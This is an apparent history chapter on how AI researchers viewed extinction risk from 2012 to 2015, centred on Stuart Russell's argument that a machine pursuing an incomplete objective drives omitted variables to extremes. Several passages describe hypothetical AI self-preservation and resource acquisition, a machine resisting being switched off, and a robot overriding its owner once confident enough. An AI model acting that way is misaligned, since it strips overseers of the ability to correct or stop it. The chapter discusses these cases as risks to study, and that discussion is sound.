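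Nils Nilsson, who had written in 1995 about the field's retreat from general programs, disagreed with Littman about speed. He thought it about 90% likely that a human-level machine would become vastly superhuman within five years, yet he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%. Jürgen Schmidhuber also considered rapid self-improvement likely and expected little conflict with people. Shane Legg was unsure how fast self-improvement would be but thought the chance of extinction might be as high as 50%. So researchers' views on rapid self-improvement don't predict very well whether they were afraid. They also had to judge what a superhuman machine would do, and they had much less evidence about that.

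Kruel asked whether researchers needed to work out how to make AI provably friendly before they built it. Littman thought such a proof was impossible, since people aren't provably friendly to one another either. That is true of people, but they can live with unfriendly neighbours partly because none of them can overrule everyone else, whereas a superintelligent machine might be able to.

Littman did not take the dates too seriously. His date of 2050 came from a half-joking graph of how quickly programs were improving at a famous logic problem. He had once surveyed his colleagues at Princeton, and he thought such a survey "says more about the mental state of researchers" than about what will happen.

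### Why did most researchers not worry?

Littman complained that whenever his group demonstrated a learning robot, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said the question "stops all useful and interesting discussion about the research", and he thought it showed that people knew too little about what such programs could do. He was surely right about his robots, and years of hearing the question would understandably make a researcher impatient with the whole subject. But being used to dismissing Skynet prepares a researcher poorly for an argument like Steve Omohundro's, which is about later machines and doesn't assume they would be hostile.

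Long timelines, the most obvious explanation, account for why few researchers worked on the problem. They don't account for the low probabilities of existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. Respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors expected the machines at almost the same time, 2048 and 2050, but the first group gave more than twice as high a probability of existential catastrophe. So the two groups must have disagreed about what the machines would do, or thought about it for different lengths of time.

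Researchers felt safe assuming the long timelines because they remembered failed forecasts. They had heard since the 1960s that human-level AI was about 25 years away. Dreyfus cited "the failure of all work in AI" when he refused to take the survey. Even methods that later succeeded were widely dismissed. In 2009 David Krueger, then a student, heard a five-minute lecture on deep learning that ended with the accepted view that such networks did not work. These failures were a good reason to distrust anyone's date for human-level AI, but not a good reason to feel sure that it was far off, because researchers who can't predict their field's progress can be wrong in either direction.

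Krueger also gives the most detailed account of how people who spoke up were treated. He went to the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, partly because he feared that AI would drive humanity extinct. He kept fairly quiet at first, unsure how people would react. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He recalls that for some years almost everyone he talked to about it mocked him or accused him of scaremongering. Later, colleagues listened politely and changed the subject, as though he belonged to a cult.

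Such reactions must have kept some people quiet. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* still began by noting that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. But fear for their reputations can't be the main reason for the low numbers, because Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity and the most-cited authors still gave an average of only 8%. Krueger didn't have to leave the field, either. When he defended his views on his research group's mailing list in early 2015, the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from his supervisor, Yoshua Bengio. Sceptics could have an unpleasant time too. One researcher wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," after Kruel's readers had criticised the experts' answers.

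Some of the disagreement was about the arguments themselves. Krueger remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers intelligence from computing power alone, as critics accused Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis of doing, but it doesn't address a machine that has more computing power and a good way of learning. Bengio also blamed the public's fears on too much science fiction. These objections sound like first reactions rather than conclusions from long study, which fits what Krueger found in Montreal. Before arriving, he had thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might welcome humanity's replacement, or might not really have considered the question. A few did welcome replacement, but most had hardly thought about it.

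The 2023 survey partly supports this. Respondents who said they had thought only a little, or hardly at all, about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. By then AI was constantly in the news, so researchers in 2012 might have answered differently. Still, the result suggests that researchers who never mentioned the risk had not necessarily considered and dismissed it.

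### What the converts remember

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had once found Legg's forecasts crazy, both began to warn of human extinction in 2023. Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which Krueger had proposed. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Bengio had also expected them to arrive much later. Language models led both men to shorten their timelines, and they then changed their views of the danger. For these two, at least, long timelines seem to have mattered a great deal, more as a reason not to examine whether AI would be safe than as an argument that it would be.

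Bengio has also said that he wanted to feel good about his work, which made the danger easier to ignore. Krueger suspects that this was common among deep-learning researchers, who had spent years as underdogs and were just starting to succeed. It probably was, but an argument isn't right just because people had a motive to ignore it. The people who welcomed the argument had motives too, such as wanting to work on the most important problem in the world.

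Hindsight affects all these recollections. Someone who came to share the worry later may describe his old opinion as blindness when he had sensible reasons for it, and someone who worried early may remember the mockery better than the interest. Krueger first wrote that Stuart Russell had started to speak about the risk around the time Bostrom's book came out, then discovered that Russell had begun a year earlier. In a 2015 message to the Montreal mailing list, which he has since published, Krueger told his colleagues that the study of very advanced AI's risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". The message is more cheerful than his later account of those years as a "long, excruciating march".

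## What did Stuart Russell argue in 2013 and 2014, and who disagreed?

Stuart Russell argued that a very capable machine could do terrible harm by pursuing exactly the objective people gave it, if that objective left out something they cared about. Norbert Wiener had made a similar argument in 1960. Russell made it as a mainstream AI researcher, when the field's programs were finally starting to work.

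Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Over 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*. Russell had also worked with the United Nations on a seismic network for monitoring the nuclear test ban, according to SCAI's *Stuart Russell* (2025).

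Russell clearly knew the subject, but some deep-learning researchers ignored him on the grounds that he belonged to "good old-fashioned AI", the work on logic and search that machine learning had largely replaced. The label didn't fit well, since Russell had published on learning and probability for years. It was also irrelevant to his argument, which applies to any machine that pursues an objective.

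### From a textbook question to a public warning

The last chapter of the textbook's first edition, in 1994, already included the question "What if we succeed?", as Chace recalls in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*. Russell's slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, reproduced the textbook's comparison of AI researchers with the literary theorists in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. When someone asks the theorists, "What if you were right?", none of them seems to have thought about it. The book also mentioned an idea it attributed to Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, that humanity's survival might matter less once humans had produced something more intelligent, and ended the passage with "Something to think about, anyway." The 2009 edition explained the intelligence explosion and cited Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so students could read about the risk in their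 main textbook years before most of their teachers discussed it.

In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which later became part of his remedy. The technique works out what reward would explain a given behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the behaviour that earns a given reward. Russell wanted to understand animals, for instance why a running animal uses one gait rather than another. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng, then a graduate student at Berkeley, published some of the first algorithms for the technique.

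Suppose a robot sees a man walk 20 metres round a flowerbed that he could have crossed in 12. People who care only about speed take the long way one time in ten, and people who care about the flowers take it nine times in ten. If the robot starts with even odds, one such walk makes it 90% sure that the man cares about the flowers, and a second makes it about 99% sure. The robot can infer this without its designer having to mention flowers. But the man may take the same path only to keep mud off his shoes, and a robot that had considered only the first two explanations would then be wrongly confident that he cares about the flowers.

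In August 2013, Russell organised a panel at the main international AI conference. In his slides for it, *The Future of AI*, he said that success in AI would matter more than anything that had happened before and might also be "the last event in human history". The panellists included Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had sat on AAAI's panel about long-term risk. Russell asked them what the best and worst cases were and whether anyone could affect which one happened.

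On 19 April 2014, *The Huffington Post* published an article for general readers by Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was timed for the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind. *The Independent* reprinted it under the headline "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence", which it attributed to Hawking. The four argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain, which shows only that such machines are possible. They also cited I. J. Good on machines that improve their own design, and wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it but its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

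They also asked what people would do if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. In Russell's slides, humanity answers the aliens' email with an out-of-office message. The comparison fairly describes the lack of preparation, since the four men could name only a handful of small institutes that worked on the problem. But people have far more influence over advanced AI than they would over aliens, because AI will arrive only if people build it. Shane Legg would have added, though, that it is hard to prepare for a machine before anyone knows how it will work.

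Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous writer who expected AGI to be benevolent, responded by coining the term "Hawking Fallacy". Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* describes it as an attempt to class any fearful reaction to AGI as irrational. The term named a conclusion rather than an error in reasoning, and it ignored Hawking's co-author Russell, who had written the textbook on AI. Hawking's fame had got the article read, but it also made it easier to treat the worry as one held by physicists rather than AI researchers.

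### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Russell gave the fullest version of his argument that November on Edge, a website where scientists discuss large questions. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reproduced the core of it. Russell wrote that the concern was machines that make very good decisions, as measured by a utility function specified by people, rather than "spooky emergent consciousness". If that function depends on only some of the variables a machine can affect, the machine "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

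A small example shows why. Suppose a program runs a factory with 10 units of electric power, which it divides between the production line, $s$, and the filters on the chimney, $f$. Its objective is output, which equals $s$. The people who live nearby care about the output and the air:

$$V = s + 4\sqrt{f}, \qquad s + f = 10$$

The best division for them is $s = 6$ and $f = 4$, which gives $V = 14$. The program's objective doesn't include air, so the program moves as much power as it can to the production line. The table shows what happens as the program becomes able to move more power away from the filters.

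| Power moved | Output (the program's objective) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 |

The program turns the filters off only because they use power that could go to production. People lose less than 0.1 from the first unit of power it moves, and 3 from the last. A weak program with a slightly wrong objective may therefore look acceptable and give little warning of what a stronger one would do with the same objective.

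Russell needed the word "often" because the program wouldn't always do such things. It would have no reason to change the colour of the factory walls, since paint doesn't compete with production for power. It also wouldn't turn off the filters if it were told to make six units and stop. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Russell's former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of the result under conditions like those in the example, where everything people value draws on limited resources and the objective omits some of what they value.

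Russell argued that even if the designers added the air to the objective, they would probably forget something else, because human values are "very difficult to pin down". People usually discover such omissions and correct them, but he added Omohundro's point that a capable system has reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. He thought that such a system with an Internet connection could do irreversible damage.

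Russell didn't claim to have proved that this would happen. He wrote that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough. Plenty of far-fetched disasters would meet that standard, but his case is stronger because he also observed in the same piece that mainstream AI research is trying to produce better decisions for any objective whatever. The field was spending billions of dollars a year on that ability, which is the dangerous part, and very little on choosing the objective.

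### How far do fission and fusion resemble AI?

The "moonshine" in Russell's title, "Of Myths and Moonshine", comes from a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell concluded that an expert's claim that something is impossible may be overturned within hours.

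But Szilard had only an idea in 1933, and he didn't know which element would work. Physicists discovered fission in uranium five years later, the first reactor ran in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. Russell also picked this example because the authority was wrong. Someone else could pick fusion power, where the experts who expected success soon were wrong for decades. Szilard's story is a good reason not to rely on confident denials, but it doesn't make a breakthrough in AI any more likely. The development of language models was more like the twelve years from idea to bomb than the single night. The network design they use dates from 2017, and most people noticed the results in late 2022.

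Szilard could also roughly calculate the energy a chain reaction would release, but nobody can do the same for the harm a given improvement in decision-making will cause.

Russell also compared AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers regard containing the hot gas as part of their job, not as a separate question of ethics. He wanted AI researchers to regard building machines that share human values as part of AI in the same way. In his slides he called this "common sense".

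Russell's comparison with fusion describes the attitude he wanted very well, but the incentives in AI are different. Fusion researchers have to contain the gas because the reaction stops if it touches the walls. An AI system with a slightly wrong objective keeps working, and may make a lot of money. A closer comparison is an old-fashioned fission reactor, which produces electricity even if nobody pays for a strong building around it, as was the case at Chernobyl.

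Russell expected companies to start working on getting machines to respect people's values long before superintelligence, because even unintelligent machines would need to do so to work in people's homes. He was right about that, as chatbot developers now put a lot of effort into making their products behave as users want. But customers can complain only about failures they notice, and the worst ones might look like good behaviour until it was too late.

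### Brooks's case for the tool view

Rodney Brooks had more experience with autonomous machines than almost anyone, because his former company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the November 2014 essay on Robohub, he argued that people were mistaking recent progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine that wants things.

He wrote that a deep-learning program could pick out pictures of cats but couldn't recognize that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander, explain its answer, or say what would follow if it were wrong. It also had no "intent". The Roomba has perhaps as much intent as any robot on the market. It comes out on schedule, avoids stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in the airflow. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

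Brooks thought that a successfully malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands better than a person's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He compared each of these to getting an aeroplane to land on a branch like a bird, which took over a hundred years from the first powered flights and depended less on faster computers than on working out the mathematics of stalling. He said that connecting the Roomba to a program that knew facts about the world was so difficult that hardly anyone was trying. He thought that people would have machines with the intentions of a lizard in 30 years if they were "spectacularly lucky", whereas Moravec had expected lizard-like machines in 2010.

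Russell named Brooks when he told the story of Rutherford and Szilard. He gave the rest of his answer in his slides, where he argued that a machine doesn't need malice to be dangerous, only competent decisions. He also argued that it doesn't need hands, because an Internet connection is enough and people already change the world "with words".

Brooks was right about malice, but a machine can do harm without it. A Roomba has no concept of people, and that makes it more likely to suck up someone's earring. It is fairly harmless because it is weak. Brooks's claim that deep learning cannot give a machine goals was also doubtful when he made it. Eleven months earlier, DeepMind had announced that a deep network had learned several Atari games by trying to increase its score, which is a goal in a weak sense.

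Brooks's remaining argument, his timetable, was his best, but he undermined it. He cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He called the timescale "a completely open question", yet said in the same essay that it would most likely take centuries. If the question is open, human-level AI could be decades away, and then preparing for it is not the "immense waste of time" he called it. By 2026 ordinary chatbots can explain at length how cats differ from salamanders. Building them did not require simulating a worm's brain, which Brooks had wanted to see before he believed in simulating a human one. He was closer to the truth about robots, which still handle objects much worse than people do.

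### Lanier and the "myth" of AI

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality, started the Edge exchange. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that AI techniques were useful but that the story around them was a religion, with an end of days and a supreme being. He objected equally to people who welcomed a machine takeover and people who feared one.

Lanier's best example was automatic translation. Researchers failed for decades to write a compact program that translated languages, then succeeded by matching new sentences with huge numbers of human translations. Language changes, so the programs need fresh examples every day. Companies took these examples from millions of translators without paying them and presented the result as a clever machine. Lanier compared this to a priesthood that has people build pyramids for a god and keeps the benefits. Writers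 and artists have since sued AI companies over much the same practice. He also pointed out that a company can't tell whether its recommendations match people's tastes or shape them, because all its customers have seen recommendations.

None of this shows that the fear is a myth. Lanier argued for that claim with a thought experiment about small, cheap drones that kill people. He said it makes no difference to the victims whether terrorists, an AI or a random process sends the drones. In his view, society has to control the drones, and talk of AI distracts from that difficult political job.

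Controlling dangerous equipment is sensible in all three cases, but harder in some than in others. Suppose a country has blocked 99 of the 100 ways to cause a disaster. A random process that tries one of the 100 finds the unblocked one 1% of the time, while a good planner looks for it first. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser replied that Lanier might as well say humans rule the planet because of their hands. Russell's reply was similar, since he worried about the quality of the decisions, whatever equipment carried them out.

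### The other replies on Edge

Edge listed 18 people who commented on Lanier's talk, of whom only Brooks and Russell had made their careers in AI. Russell's comment appeared after most of the others, so he could answer earlier commenters, who had no chance to reply in the same exchange.

The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law. Russell agreed that this was a bad argument, but complained that many contributors were attacking bad arguments and ignoring those of Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser added that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did. The two wanted to start work early because they thought the problem would take decades to solve.

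Kevin Kelly wrote that, as far as he knew, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. MIRI answered with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that its own software nearly bankrupted in 2012 before anyone could react. The software was not very intelligent and failed because of a botched update, so the example supports Wiener's worry about speed more than Russell's about objectives. Kelly later argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He accepted that it makes little sense to rank a Go program against a search engine, but argued that by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than gorillas" would mean nothing either, and gorillas would have no reason to worry about people.

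Steven Pinker made his most useful objection a few weeks later in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He considered Russell's case, a machine that pursues one goal so cleverly that it overrides its other goals, and replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design safeguards. He said progress was "hype-defyingly slow", so people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

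This is right if progress is slow and mistakes are visible, and it is how engineers made lifts and cars safe. But progress has not stayed slow. The factory example shows why gradual feedback may mislead, as three of the four steps towards disaster caused almost no loss. Pinker also assumed that the machine would leave the screwdriver alone. Russell later told people who would simply switch a superintelligent machine off that they could no more do this than beat the Go champion AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

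Russell also had some support on Edge. Pamela McCorduck, the historian to whom Fredkin had confided his worries in the 1970s, wrote that the perils were "just as real" as the benefits.

Outside the Edge discussion, the philosopher Alva Noë defended the tool view in its purest form. He argued that people used IBM's Watson to play *Jeopardy!* just as they use clocks to tell the time, and that Watson itself answered nothing. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), which quotes him, observed that the sceptics were mostly disputing what AI was at the time, and that even Lanier thought humanlike machines likely by about 2100. Noë may be right about who was playing, but it makes no difference to the neighbours of a machine like Russell's whether the program turned off the filters or its owners used the program to do it.

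In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed his replies to critics and labeled each with the point in dispute. He labeled six of the nine as partly about timelines. The labels are his own, but they fit the Edge exchange, where hardly anyone tried to show that a machine with an incomplete objective would be safe.

### Other academics who spoke up

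Russell was the most prominent of several AI academics who spoke publicly about the risks in these years. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a paper in 2012 on how to confine a superintelligent program so that it could not escape or persuade people to release it. He also argued that some AI research was dangerous enough to restrict, which Russell did not. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was writing a book on the singularity that described it as both an existential threat and an opportunity. His colleague Andrew Davison, who worked on robot vision, wrote on his website that he had taken the subject very seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb" in scientific circles. Russell said that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed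 to take the issue seriously. Those private remarks can't be checked, but many of the field's leaders soon signed a public statement on the subject.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that was closed to journalists. It invited leading AI researchers along with economists, lawyers and people who studied existential risk. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, told the meeting there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes. He said the machines "will not be under our control", and that people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries.

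The open letter that followed on 11 January was much milder. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell and Norvig signed it, along with the three founders of DeepMind and the best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Other signatories included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, and, from outside the field, Hawking and Elon Musk. Several thousand people eventually added their names.

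The letter referred to "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its passage on AI's benefits repeated the April 2014 article almost word for word, including the remark that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. But it left out the warning that followed in the article, that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. Loss of control came up only in the attached research agenda, which Russell co-wrote. The agenda mostly covered nearer-term problems, such as jobs, legal liability and how to verify that software works, and it quoted Horvitz's questions about superintelligence without answering them.

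A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone feared extinction. LeCun signed and later became one of the best-known critics of that fear. Hinton and Bengio signed eight years before they began to warn of extinction. The mild wording is probably why so many of them could agree. The letter also had practical results. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it divided about $7 million among 37 projects.

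Ng, who had helped Russell develop inverse reinforcement learning, disagreed. In March 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### What Russell thinks now

Russell still sees the problem the same way and has worked out his solution in more detail. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) used the term "standard model" for the usual approach to AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective that it knows. He wants to replace it with machines that are uncertain what people want and have to learn it from them.

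He and his colleagues at Berkeley showed in 2016 why such a machine might accept an off switch. Suppose a robot has a plan that will benefit its owner by 10 if it is a good plan and cost him 10 if it is bad, and let $p$ be the probability, in the robot's estimate, that it is good. The robot can go ahead, or it can let the owner decide, knowing that he judges correctly nine times out of ten:

$$\text{go ahead: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

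$$\text{let him decide: } 0.9 \times 10p - 0.1 \times 10(1-p) = 10p - 1$$

At $p = 0.6$, going ahead is worth 2 and letting him decide is worth 5, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It overrides him once $p$ exceeds 0.9, when its confidence is greater than his reliability. The design is safe because the robot is uncertain, so a robot that is confident for bad reasons is as dangerous as one with a fixed objective. Companies have trained their leading models on human writing and feedback rather than building them this way.

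His view of regulation has changed more. In 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field wanted to regulate basic research, and that doing so seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He argued that this would only require adequate safety measures from companies whose own leaders spoke of a risk of extinction. At the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he compared the companies' race to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth and said governments should not allow it.
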